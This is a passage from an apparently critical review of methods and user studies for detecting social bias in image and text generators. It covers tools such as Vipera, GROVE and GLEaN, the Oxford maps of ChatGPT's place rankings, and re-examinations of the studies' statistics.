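In a user study, people compared pictures from the search's prompts with pictures from random prompts and chose the set that looked less biased. A majority chose the search's pictures in only four of 40 comparisons. But most of the biases that the search found were about settings, such as a dog that FLUX.1 Schnell always placed on grass. The search also found that FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists, but Cohen and colleagues had first instructed the language model to vary gender, race and age, so someone again had to think of the question.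 Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model's estimate of a plausible range may itself be biased.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes another search, designed to produce readable prompts because some earlier methods produced gibberish. It found that small changes in wording can greatly amplify a bias. Such searches suit developers who want to find a model's worst cases, but ordinary users can learn little from them about typical prompts, because the searches are designed to select extreme ones.

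### Testing the suggestions on new data

The more suggestions a user checks, the more false alarms there will be. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) addresses this problem in a study of language models that made decisions on job, loan and university applications. A language model read 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might influence them. For each factor, the program wrote two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and tested the proposal on 766 to 2,500 applications.

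The test counts only the pairs in which the decision changed. If a factor has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor has no effect. The program divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors it tests (a Bonferroni correction), so with 20 factors, each would need a p-value below 0.25%.

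Across seven models from 2025, the method found known biases as well as new ones, such as preferences related to Spanish fluency and formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion. In hiring, all the gender effects the method reported favoured women, so someone who tested only for a preference for men would have missed them. The method leaves out factors that a model openly cites in its reasoning because it is designed to find hidden influences, but a general bias tool would have to include those factors.

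Arcuschin and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions, which are easier to test than pictures. But their approach of suggesting biases in one step and testing for them in another would also work for an image tool, which could propose attributes from one batch of pictures and count them in another.

### Vipera's route from doctors to nurses

Vipera, by Huang and colleagues, combines suggestions with the user's own ideas, whereas the methods described so far run with little or no help from the user. An early prototype showed the contents of the pictures as a large network of linked circles. The five auditors the team interviewed found it a useful checklist, but three said it took too long to go through, so the finished tool shows a small tree instead.

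In the paper's hypothetical example, an auditor starts with 15 pictures from the prompt "A cinematic photo of a doctor". The multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the objects in four of them under "foreground" and "background". Vipera merges the four lists and keeps at most five items, chosen at random so that rare objects are as likely to be kept as common ones. The resulting tree has a doctor and a nurse in the foreground, and an office and medical equipment in the background.

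The auditor right-clicks on "doctor", adds the attribute "gender" and sets its values to "male" and "female". GPT-5-mini labels every picture, and a bar inside the tree shows that all the doctors are men. Pointing at part of a bar highlights the matching pictures, and pointing at a picture shows its labels, so the auditor can check the labels against the pictures.

When the auditor runs out of ideas, Vipera displays two pictures and suggests a criterion on which they differ. Here it suggests "stethoscope", and the new bar shows that some of the doctors don't have one. It also suggests replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the prompt. The auditor accepts, and Vipera generates the new pictures, adds a branch for nurses and copies both criteria into it. The bars are stacked, with a different colour for each prompt, so the auditor can compare the two occupations.

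Comparing two pictures can suggest only criteria on which they differ. If all 15 doctors are men, no pair from that set differs in gender, so the tool has the most difficulty suggesting a criterion when the skew is most extreme. In the example, the auditor thinks of gender without help, and Vipera suggests the stethoscope. Pairing a doctor with a nurse could bring up gender if the nurses are women. A tool could also list what all the pictures have in common.

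### Four versions and 24 participants

Huang and colleagues tested Vipera with 20 students and four expert auditors, all aged 20 to 29. The students already had some familiarity with auditing, so they were not typical non-experts. Participants examined Stable Diffusion XL, starting from prompts such as "A couple on their wedding day", and had 15 minutes with each version of the tool. They all used version A first, then half used B and half used C, and all used version D last.

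| Version | Tree | AI suggestions | Criteria written by AI | Prompts written by AI | Bookmarks per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | – | – | 1.2 |
| B | Yes | No | – | – | 1.2 |
| C | No | Yes | 87.2% | 61.8% | 0.9 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 78.4% | 50.8% | 0.8 |

Participants used more criteria in all three guided versions than in version A, and they used the most in version D. They also tried more prompts and generated more pictures in the versions with AI suggestions. Yet they bookmarked fewer charts and pictures as evidence. Huang and colleagues used bookmarks as a rough measure of findings and suggest that participants shifted their effort from recording to exploring. Many of the suggested criteria may also have produced no findings.

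The fixed order makes these results hard to interpret. By the time participants reached D, they had spent half an hour on the same topic, often with the same prompts. They had more practice but fewer easy discoveries left, as some pointed out. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already used the full tool might judge a simpler version by what it lacked. That's a fair concern, but giving each version to a separate group would have avoided both problems.

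B and C make a fairer comparison because both came second, so practice can't easily explain the difference between them. The tree alone didn't noticeably increase the number of prompts or pictures, while the suggestions did. However, each group had only 12 people.

Participants had mixed opinions of the tree. One realised that a picture could be broken down into individual elements instead of treated as a whole. Others found the tree overwhelming, and two felt that it pressured them and limited their freedom. Five thought that the suggestions became repetitive or uninteresting over time, and two said that the suggested prompts changed too much at once, which made comparisons difficult.

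### Checking the statistics

Participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales. They reported less mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort with version C than with version A. They rated their own performance higher with version D than with version A.

The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only chance differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test counts differences in both directions, which doubles the p-value. For performance, Huang and colleagues also give a corrected p-value of 0.0397, six times the original, which is consistent with a correction for the six scales. The table applies the same correction to the two-sided values.

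| Comparison | Reported p | Two-sided p | Two-sided p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance, D vs A | 0.0066 | 0.013 | 0.079 |
| Lower mental demand, C vs A | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Less effort, C vs A | 0.0086 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Less time pressure, C vs A | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.37 |
| Lower physical demand, C vs A | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.46 |
| More time pressure, D vs C | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.16 |

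With two-sided tests, only the reduction in mental demand remains significant at the 5% level. Two-sided tests are safer here because adding a feature could plausibly make a tool either easier or harder to use, and the results for time pressure went both ways. One-sided tests can be legitimate if the researchers have good reason to rule out an effect in the other direction. The improvement in self-rated performance therefore remains uncertain.

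The usefulness ratings were also slightly favourable at best. Participants gave the tree an average of 3.50 and the AI suggestions 3.67, which Huang and colleagues interpret as generally helpful. They describe the scale as having seven points, which would put the midpoint at 4 and make both ratings slightly unfavourable. If the scale actually had five points, like the one for familiarity with auditing, both would be slightly favourable.

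Even a clear rise in findings would not have shown that participants found more bias, because almost all of them paid a lot of attention to flaws in picture quality, such as distorted faces and floating dishes. Some did report racial bias or a lack of diversity, but the study had no list of known biases to check their reports against.

### Wrong labels that users accepted

Many participants noticed that the AI labeller had made mistakes, but only about half of them tried to correct the labels or have the pictures relabelled, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. An auditor whom Huang and colleagues interviewed before building Vipera estimated that such labelling tools work about 90% of the time. At that rate, about four in five charts of 15 pictures would contain at least one wrong label.

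The 15-minute limit may have discouraged corrections, because editing each picture's label means opening a menu and a separate window. Huang and colleagues suggest showing how confident the labeller is and making corrections easier. Both would probably help, although the labeller can be confident in a wrong label.

A larger study also found that people readily accepted AI judgements. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. Participants were supposed to make the final decisions, but they often accepted the flags and drafts with little change. Leaving the final decision to users may therefore catch fewer errors than designers hope.

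### Whether suggestions widen a search or steer it

Suggestions seem to both widen and narrow what users look for. With AI help, participants in Park and colleagues' study explored a wider range of approaches, and the share of their attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the suggestions also influenced what participants tried next, and sometimes narrowed it. The study concerned shopping advice, not skewed sets of pictures, though a user who has just accepted the suggestion "stethoscope" might similarly check coats and clipboards next instead of skin tone.

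The high share of AI-written criteria in Vipera may mean that participants accepted ideas they would never have had, or that they clicked on suggestions because it was easier than typing their own. One expert said that if he had not used the basic version first, he would probably have relied on the AI and missed what he learned from looking at the pictures, "since I am a lazy person". Having all participants use the basic version first weakens the study's statistics, but it may have kept them from relying on the AI in this way.

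A tool's suggestions can also lead each person to check more attributes while making everyone's searches more alike. Suppose 20 people each choose three attributes to check, and half of those 60 choices are attributes that nobody else chose. Together they would cover more than 30 attributes. If they all checked the same ten suggested attributes instead, each person would check more than three times as many, but the group would cover only ten. This matters most for a project like WeAudit, which depends on users noticing different things.

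The language model that makes the suggestions may also share the image model's biases. For example, if it defaults to long, rectangular dinner tables, it may never suggest checking table shape, which MIRAGE's participants noticed.

For non-experts, a sensible compromise would be to show the pictures first and ask users to write down what they notice before any suggestions appear. The tool could then suggest a few attributes that the user didn't list, including some that are the same in every picture. Keeping the user's and the AI's ideas in separate columns would let researchers see which ideas led to findings that were confirmed in a new set of pictures.

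## Displays of many generated texts

A viewer can glance at 50 pictures and estimate how many show women. But reading 50 biographies of 100 words each takes about 20 minutes, and by the end most readers will have forgotten how the early ones described people.

There is also no agreed way to measure how much two texts differ. "She ran the hospital" and "She cleaned the hospital" differ by one word, but that word matters a great deal to anyone looking for bias. "The physician finished her rounds" and "After seeing her last patient, the doctor went home" share few words but tell nearly the same story. A program that counts shared words will rate the two hospital sentences as near-duplicates and the two doctor sentences as very different. A program that compares meanings avoids some of these mistakes, but its designer still has to decide whether names, jobs, tone or plot matter most.

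### Reading probabilities from the model

A tool can sometimes show a bias using a language model's word probabilities, without generating any text. Google PAIR's interactive article *What Have Language Models Learned?* (July 2021) let readers look for bias this way in BERT, an early language model that learned by guessing missing words in Wikipedia articles and books.

Readers typed a sentence with a blank and saw the words BERT predicted as most likely to fill it. They could also compare two sentences that differed in one detail. For a sentence about what people buy, the most likely words for one state included cattle and horses, while those for New York included clothes, books and art. BERT also predicted that people named Elsie were older than people named Lauren, and it predicted more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane.

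These figures involve no sampling, so they have no margin of error from chance, but they can still mislead. The most likely birth years included 1800, 1900 and 2000, because round numbers are common in books. When the sentence began with a year, the gap between "he" and "she" shrank between 1908 and 2018 by about the same amount for every job. Real occupations changed much less evenly. Accounting, for example, went from mostly male to mostly female.

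A test of one blank can also miss a bias that appears elsewhere. Google PAIR describes Zari, a version of BERT with extra training on sentences in which gendered nouns, such as "lady" and "gentleman", were swapped. Zari gave "she" and "he" equal probabilities for both nurses and doctors. But names weren't swapped, and Zari still linked masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as BERT did.

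Bias in a biography or a reference letter may be spread over many sentences. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(text) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

As with pictures, there are too many possible texts to add up all their probabilities. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows more than 10⁸⁹ different texts of 20 words. Outsiders also often can't see the word probabilities of commercial models. Most tools therefore generate a sample of whole answers and compare them.

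### Repeating one prompt up to 1,000 times

For *Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge* (2023), Brath, Bradley and Jonker sent the same prompt to a language model between 60 and 1,000 times. They wanted to see what the model had learned, and assumed that its strongest associations would appear most often in the responses.

Brath and colleagues asked ChatGPT and a model from Cohere to continue a passage from *Alice in Wonderland* 60 times each, and displayed each answer as a row. The rows line up where each answer starts to match the book, with matching words in green and the rest in black. For a passage often quoted online, many answers matched for about 30 or 60 words and then departed from the book, usually at the end of a sentence. Only one of ChatGPT's 60 answers to this passage contained no matching text, compared with 29 for a less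 familiar passage. The rows are easy to compare because there is one correct text to measure them against. A request for a doctor's biography has no such text, so this display wouldn't transfer easily to detecting bias.

Their mind maps don't need a correct answer. For each map, the program collects about 1,000 answers to a broad prompt, such as a request for the plot of *Alice in Wonderland*. It discards unusable answers, then finds the most common names and recurring phrases of four or more words. The prompt is at the centre of the map, names branch from the prompt, and phrases branch from the names. Larger circles represent more repetitions.

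The same map could show which names and phrases a model uses for nurses, but two design choices would make this harder. The program ranks phrases by adding their length to their frequency, so a ten-word phrase that occurs twice scores the same as a four-word phrase that occurs eight times. It also draws each phrase only once, so if "devoted to her patients" occurred with both Maria and Anna, the map would attach it to only one of them.

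Brath and colleagues also repeatedly asked ChatGPT for ten associations with *Alice in Wonderland*. They counted the answers, asked for associations with the most common ones, and joined the results into a graph. This method would be easy to adapt to study bias by asking for ten associations with "nurse". But a model might leave gender out of such a list and still make every nurse in its stories a woman, so the graph couldn't replace a sample of stories. They report no user test of any of these displays.

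### Lists that line up similar sentences

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero and colleagues (2024) kept the full text of every answer on screen and used colour to guide the reader. They had interviewed eight people who study language models or build products with them. All eight read outputs by hand, and many pasted them into spreadsheets. Two were artists and researchers who compared how models wrote about heterosexual and homosexual couples.

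The tool can arrange answers in a grid, for example with a column for each model, and can highlight text in several ways. "Exact matches" colours long stretches of words that several answers share. "Unique words" first removes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), then highlights five words in each answer that are frequent there but rare in the other answers. Standard lists of stop words usually include "he" and "she", so if 19 biographies of doctors used "he" and one used "she", this feature would probably not highlight "she".

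The most popular feature among the study's participants was a new method called Positional Diction Clustering. It groups sentences from different answers if they use similar words and occur at a similar point in their answers. For two sentences X and Y,

word similarity = (words of X found in Y + words of Y found in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

Take two invented sentences, "The doctor checked his notes" and "The doctor checked her notes". Four of the five words in each sentence occur in the other, so the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. The program then computes

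score = 1.5 × word similarity + position similarity

and considers joining two sentences' groups if the score is above 1.2. It joins them only if at least 70% of the sentences in the new group would come from different answers, which stops it from collecting repetitions within one answer.

If position similarity runs from 0 to 1, two sentences at the same point in their answers need a word similarity of only about 0.13 to be grouped together. Two seven-word sentences could reach that by sharing the word "the". This may be why some groups grew so large that it was unclear what their sentences had in common.

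The tool can show each group in its own colour within the grid, or list the group's sentences under one another. In the list, it greys out any word that matches the word in the same position on the line above. With the two invented sentences, only "her" would stand out on the second line, which helps someone checking for gender bias. But if the second sentence were "The young doctor checked her notes", "young" would shift the words after it by one place, and no word after "The" would turn grey.

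Gero and colleagues compared the tool with a plain list in a study of 24 graduate students. Given nine drafts of an email, the students did equally well with both, probably because they could read all nine. Given 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, they wrote down more differences between the models with the tool than with the list, but the paper describes no check of whether those differences were real.

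In eight case studies, people brought their own tasks, and one pair audited how models treat markers of identity. One of them liked the list of grouped sentences because it showed stock phrases that the model reused for different historical events and writers. Another participant generated poems and story continuations that varied too much for the program to group.

### How GROVE turns texts into a graph

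GROVE, the graph display by Reif and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. **Split.** The program breaks each answer into words. Users can choose phrases or sentences instead, which gives a coarser picture.
2. **Link.** It joins each word to the next, so every answer becomes a chain.
3. **Merge.** It compares words from different chains and combines those that are identical or similar in meaning.
4. **Simplify.** It combines words that always follow one another into a single label.
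5. **Draw.** It arranges the labels from left to right in reading order and draws each answer as one continuous line through them. Words that occur in more answers are larger and lie closer to the middle.

For the merging step, the program compares the words' embeddings and computes

score = cosine similarity − (difference in word position) / 20

By default, it merges words that score above 0.5. Identical words have a cosine similarity of 1, so by this formula they merge if they are fewer than ten places apart.

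Suppose a model produces these three sentences:

- Doctor Reed finished his shift.
- Doctor Reed finished her shift.
- Nurse Reed finished her shift.

If only identical words merge, the graph looks like this, with the number of sentences in brackets:

```
Doctor (2) --\                         /-- his (1) --\
              >-- Reed finished (3) --<               >-- shift (3)
Nurse (1)  --/                         \-- her (2) --/
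```

GROVE draws a separate line through its graph for each answer. Without these lines, a reader could trace a route from "Nurse" to "his", although no sentence contains both. The line that starts at "Nurse" goes only to "her", so the graph shows the link between job and gender, which two separate bar charts would not.

With 20 answers, though, so many lines of the same colour pass through "Reed finished" that following one is difficult. If the user clicks on "Nurse", GROVE blurs every answer without that word and rearranges the graph around the rest, which makes the lines easier to follow. A list beside the graph shows the full texts, and selecting one highlights its line.

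GROVE does not merge words if doing so would create a loop. If one answer reads "Reed thanked Shaw" and another reads "Shaw thanked Reed", merging all the matching words would make a line from "Reed" to "thanked" and another from "thanked" back to "Reed". A graph with such a loop has no clear reading order, so GROVE leaves at least one of the words unmerged. That word then appears in two places, both times smaller than the word's true frequency would justify.

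Pronouns could cause a more serious problem. GROVE compares stop words by their neighbouring words, which makes sense for "the" because it means little alone. But most lists of stop words include "his" and "her". If GROVE's list does too, it would compare the pronouns in "finished his shift" and "finished her shift" by their identical neighbours, give them a perfect score, and merge them. This would hide the difference the user was looking for. A tool for detecting bias should exempt pronouns from this rule.

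The sliders for simplifying the graph carry a similar risk. One lowers the threshold for merging words, which could combine related ones such as "doctor" and "nurse". The other fades words that occur in only a few answers, which might include those describing the only woman in a set of biographies.

### Comparing three presidents

GROVE can also combine the answers to several prompts in one graph, with a colour for each prompt. Reif and colleagues demonstrate this by asking for one-sentence summaries of the Trump, Obama and Taft presidencies. Many of the sentences about Trump and Obama began with "presidency was marked by" and then diverged. Those about Taft varied more from the start.

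The graph makes the shared template easier to notice than three separate lists would. It is less useful for detecting political bias. A user would have to read the branches after "marked by" to see whether the model praised one president and criticised another, and even then, different descriptions are not necessarily biased, because the presidents did different things. Paired prompts about an invented doctor, differing only in the doctor's gender, would be a clearer test of bias.

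These graphs suit short answers with a similar structure. In a graph of English translations of one French poem, for example, it is easy to follow where the translations separate and rejoin. But when Reif and colleagues graphed stories about Seattle generated at a temperature of 1, the graph's lines were too tangled to read.

### What GROVE's experiments tested

Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments that compared the graph with a plain scrolling list. Participants played the role of game designers and looked at descriptions of fantasy monsters and places. Each person used both displays, with different texts in each.

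| Task | Recruited | Analysed | More accurate display | Advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 47 | 36 | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Answer questions about one set | 44 | 26 | List | 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) |
| Answer questions comparing two sets | 40 | 40 | List | 10 points (4 to 16) |

All three differences are statistically significant. The analysis excluded people who didn't complete the task with both displays, some of whom had run out of time. This removed 11 people from the first experiment and 18 from the second, or 41% of the second experiment's recruits. If one display slowed people down, the ones who struggled most with it may be missing from the results.

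The task on which the graph did best, picking the more varied of two sets of texts, has little to do with social bias, because a set of biographies can vary widely in wording and still be entirely about men. The two sets came from the same prompt, but the model generated one at a temperature 0.1 higher. Reif and colleagues counted that set as the more varied one without measuring its variety. A small rise in temperature doesn't always increase variety, as their own example of a model that kept naming Zeus shows, so some of the answers they counted as correct may have been wrong.

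Comparing two sets of texts is closer to detecting bias. Participants saw 20 texts from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which set mentioned a certain name more often. Someone checking for bias might ask whether a model mentions leadership more often in letters about men than in letters about women. The list was better for comparing sets, especially for questions about names, phrases and percentages.

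The result might change with more text. A list of 40 short descriptions is manageable, but a list of 400 would not be, although that many might also make the graph hard to read. A simple count would probably answer a question about frequency better than either display. Reif and colleagues acknowledge that a histogram is often clearer than the graph when a model has to pick a random number.

In all three experiments, participants tended to say that the graph was better for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, but in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list. About 80% liked the idea of combining the displays. This seems sensible, since users could spot a repeated template in the graph and see its context in the list, but none of the experiments tested the combination.

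### Maps of how ChatGPT ranks places

Graphs and highlighted lists are mainly research tools, but a project from the Oxford Internet Institute reached the public by reducing each answer to a single place name, which is easy to count and map. *The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, analyses 20.3 million answers that they collected from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. They published the maps in January 2026, with a website where people can look up results for their own country, city or neighbourhood.

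Each query named two places and asked which one fitted a description better, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A separate instruction required the model to pick one and reply with only its name. The project used 311 descriptions, such as "safer", "has better bread" and "has smellier people". For each description, it compared every pair of the 197 countries in both orders, which took 38,612 queries (197 × 196). It did the same for US and Brazilian states, US and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

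Reversing the order matters because GPT-4o-mini always picked the first country for some questions. If the model chose Germany both times, Germany gained a point and Brazil lost one. If its answer changed with the order, neither country's score changed. A country's total could range from −196 to 196. About 16% of the comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often for insulting questions about people's looks or intelligence.

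Costa Rica ranked first for "better vibes" and North Korea last. France came first for both art and bread. High-income countries ranked near the top for "smarter", and most African countries were in the lowest group. In London, New York and Rio, the neighbourhoods that ranked highest for beautiful people tended to be whiter or richer. Maps of these rankings need almost no explanation, and most users know enough about their own country or city to question its rank.

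The scores don't show how strongly the model favours one place over another. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 to make the answers consistent. A model that would pick Germany 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it about 98% of the time at 0.1. A country that narrowly beat every other country could therefore score nearly as high as one that won overwhelmingly. Scores in the middle of the scale are ambiguous too, because a country that ties every comparison gets the same score as one that wins half and loses half.

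The forced choice also differs from ordinary use. When Kerche and colleagues used ChatGPT's normal website to ask for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria instead of naming one country. They argue that the forced choice exposes associations that polite answers hide. That is plausible, but a user who never sees a forced-choice answer may encounter the bias in a weaker form or not at all.

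Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* attributes the model's rankings to biases in its training data. Uneven data is a likely cause, but Kerche and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o-mini's training data and describe their discussion as interpretive. They also didn't compare the rankings with outside statistics. Some of the differences on the map for "safer" may match real differences in crime, but there is no sensible reference for "smellier people".

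News outlets spread the results further. FlowingData, a site about data graphics, reports that the *Washington Post* charted and mapped the rankings of US cities and states. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reported that ChatGPT perceives the city as having fewer attractive residents and that the city ranked first for drug use. A reader could take the second result as a fact about San Francisco. The headline also suggests that ChatGPT has a settled opinion, but the results are counts of forced choices by one version of one model.

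### How the writing task changes the ranking

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rankings stay the same when a model has a task to do. The study used 15 countries, six descriptions and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. Each model chose between two countries, either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering, and the team repeated every query 20 times.

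For each model and description, the researchers compared every pair of writing tasks. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had much smaller effects, though they checked this on only one model.

All five models also favoured richer countries in the Global North more after the plain question than on average across the tasks, and favoured the Global South more when writing a video script. On subjective questions, such as which country has better vibes, the models from Mistral, Qwen and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South overall. So a map based on plain questions may not describe what a model will write in an article or a script. These results don't refute the Oxford maps, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini and used far fewer countries.

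A public map could let users switch between models and writing tasks. If Nigeria ranked low in answers to a plain question but near the middle in a video script, users would see that the model's ranking of countries depends on the task.

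## Whether the displays help non-experts notice bias

Suppose 90% of a model's pictures of doctors show men. A display of these pictures could lead a user to notice that most of the doctors are men, judge correctly that the share is closer to 90% than to 60%, trust the model less for this kind of picture, or act differently, for example by rewording the prompt. One outcome doesn't guarantee the others. A user can notice the skew but think it harmless, or lose trust in the model after reading a warning without noticing the skew.

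Most studies of the tools measured only one or two of these outcomes. GROVE's experiments tested how accurately people read a set of texts, while DiffusionWorldViewer's interviews and WeAudit's follow-up survey mostly recorded how people described their own thinking.

### How well people notice bias without help

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw example training pictures for a prototype program that recognises emotions in faces. In one version the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, and in another all the faces were white. When asked whether the program treated every racial group equally, most participants reported no bias. They became suspicious mainly when the program made biased mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's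 correctly.

In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to report bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), which reports the experiments, concludes that people judge a program by its performance rather than by the make-up of its training data.

Users may be better at noticing bias in a grid of generated pictures than these participants were with training pictures. The skewed faces were in plain view, but a participant could have seen that all the happy faces were white without realising that a program trained on them might misjudge Black people. Users of an image model don't need to make that inference, because the pictures they see are the model's output.

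People also disagree about whether a visible skew matters. For *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed each of 2,179 US adults three pages of image search results that earlier research had identified as biased and one neutral page of trees or flowers. The table shows the share who rated each kind of page as at least somewhat harmful.

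| Search terms | What the pages left out | Marginalised genders | Other genders | Marginalised races | Other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "professor style" or "doctor" | Women | 69% | 45% | 55% | 62% |
| "weddings" or "romantic couples" | Same-sex couples | 42% | 24% | 28% | 35% |
| "babies" or "CEO" | People who aren't white | 75% | 56% | 63% | 66% |

These skews were total, yet many participants didn't consider them harmful. People of marginalised genders or sexual orientations gave higher harm ratings than others, but people of marginalised races did not, and Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why.

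Participants' written explanations show why some were satisfied with a skewed page. The team analysed 108 explanations from people who had rated a page harmless. In 31, the participant thought the results were diverse enough, often because several races appeared, and overlooked gender or sexual orientation. In another 47, the participant thought the search engine was working as it should. In 36 of 108 neutral responses, the participant had noticed the lack of representation but wasn't sure it did any harm.

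The study can't show how many people would notice these skews on their own, because its rating scale, which ran from "totally unharmful bias" to "totally harmful bias", revealed to participants that there was a bias to find.

A third experiment came closer to ordinary use of an image generator. In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) had 437 US adults use a mock image application in August 2024. Participants chose two of six occupations, such as surgeon and banker, and received four pictures of each. Half the participants got only pictures of men, and the other half got two men and two women per occupation.

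A model that produced men and women equally often would have about a 1 in 256 chance of producing eight men in a row. Yet the all-male pictures had no significant overall effect on trust or on participants' intention to use AI. The estimated effect on trust was −0.08 on a five-point scale (95% interval about −0.24 to 0.08), so a large average drop is unlikely. But trust was already low, averaging 2.08 out of 5, so it had little room to fall. Participants may also have noticed that the pictures showed only men and found this unremarkable, since most people expect many surgeons and bankers to be men.

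### GLEaN's experiment

Ding and colleagues tested GLEaN's averaged portraits on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The sample was chosen to match the US population by gender, race, age and political affiliation. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, 291 remained, aged 18 to 85. Of these, 150 had been randomly assigned to see portraits and 141 to see a data table.

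The survey had five steps:

1. Participants rated five statements about AI, such as "I generally trust the outputs of AI systems".
2. They looked at 40 captioned portraits, or at a table with 40 rows that gave the percentages of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. They couldn't return to this page later.
3. They described how the AI depicted blue-collar, white-collar, criminal, benevolent and vulnerable people. One scale ran from "much more female" to "much more male", and another from "much darker" to "much lighter" skin.
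4. They answered questions about their understanding, their concern, what they planned to do, and the format.
5. They rated reworded versions of the five opening statements.

The display didn't sort the prompts into the five groups, so participants had to generalise from what they remembered. Both sets of participants reported that blue-collar, white-collar and criminal roles skewed male. They also reported darker skin for criminal and vulnerable people and lighter skin for white-collar workers. These answers match the model's documented skews.

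Across both formats, average trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13 on a five-point scale, and belief that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64. The table compares the two formats.

| Measure | Portraits | Data table | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust in AI outputs | −0.42 | −0.60 | 0.064 |
| Change in belief that AI treats groups equally | −0.64 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| "I understand the patterns" | 3.57 | 3.77 | 0.11 |
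| The format communicated clearly | 3.87 | 4.11 | 0.034 |
| The format would work for the public | 3.66 | 3.93 | 0.032 |
| Would share what they saw | 3.20 | 3.55 | 0.018 |
| Would support mandatory audits | 4.16 | 4.07 | 0.54 |
| Viewing time | 56 seconds | 83 seconds | below 0.001 |

Ding and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of 1%, and only the difference in viewing time met it. They conclude that portraits communicate bias as effectively as a table, in about a third less time.

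### What participants might have said without a display

The experiment had no control condition in which participants saw only ordinary single pictures or no pictures, so it can't show that either format is better than normal use of an image generator. Many people already know that AI can be biased, and they could guess that a model would draw criminals with darker skin and executives with lighter skin. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that participants' assumptions may have influenced their answers.

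One result suggests that participants' answers didn't simply reflect what was on the screen. On average, both groups described benevolent people as slightly more female than male, but four of the five portraits in that category looked like men, and the table's figures for the same five prompts average about 60% men. Participants may have relied on a stereotype of caring women, or they may have counted the nurse, whom Ding and colleagues had classed as white-collar.

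The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because the wording of the question changed and there was no comparison group. Participants rated the statement that AI systems "treat all groups of people equally" before seeing the display, and the statement that AI technologies "represent all groups of people equally" afterwards. Someone could agree with the first and disagree with the second without having changed their mind. A group that answered both versions without seeing a display would have shown how much of the drop came from the wording.

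Survey participants didn't estimate percentages, so the survey didn't test whether they judged the size of a skew correctly. People would probably misjudge it from the portraits. The table listed 57% men for "an activist" and 98% for "a gang member", but both portraits looked like men. In two other cases, the table listed a majority of women (56% of the welfare recipients and 58% of the volunteers), but a face-analysis program classified both portraits as men. The mismatch could come from the portraits, the program or the table's labels.

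### Whether portraits work as well as a table

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two displays work equally well, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, especially with a 1% significance threshold. With groups of this size, Ding and colleagues would have missed a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. A difference that size is about 0.3 points out of five on the question about understanding the patterns.

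Trust fell 0.18 points more with the table than with the portraits (95% confidence interval about −0.01 to 0.37). The two formats may be equally effective, but the table could also be considerably better at lowering trust. At the upper end of the interval, its effect would be nearly twice the portraits' effect of 0.42.

To show that two displays are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then test whether the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.2 points, this comparison would fail that test.

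The difference in viewing time is well supported. Participants spent an average of 1.4 seconds per portrait and 2.1 seconds per table row, so both groups were skimming. But saving time is an advantage only if people learn as much, and the table was rated slightly better for clarity, understanding and suitability for the public. Ding and colleagues suggest that participants were more familiar with tables, which is plausible, but familiarity would also be a good reason to use a table.

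### The result for Republicans

Ding and colleagues also checked whether the effect of the format depended on participants' gender, race or politics. They ran 114 such tests, and two were significant at the 1% level. If the format made no difference to any group, chance would produce about one such result on average, and it would produce two or more about a third of the time if the tests were independent.

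Men who saw portraits described white-collar workers as lighter-skinned than men who saw a table did. Republicans who saw portraits rated the patterns as a more serious concern (3.90 out of 5) than Republicans who saw a table (3.02), while Democrats and independents showed no significant difference. Ding and colleagues suggest that portraits may reach people who otherwise respond less to information about AI bias.

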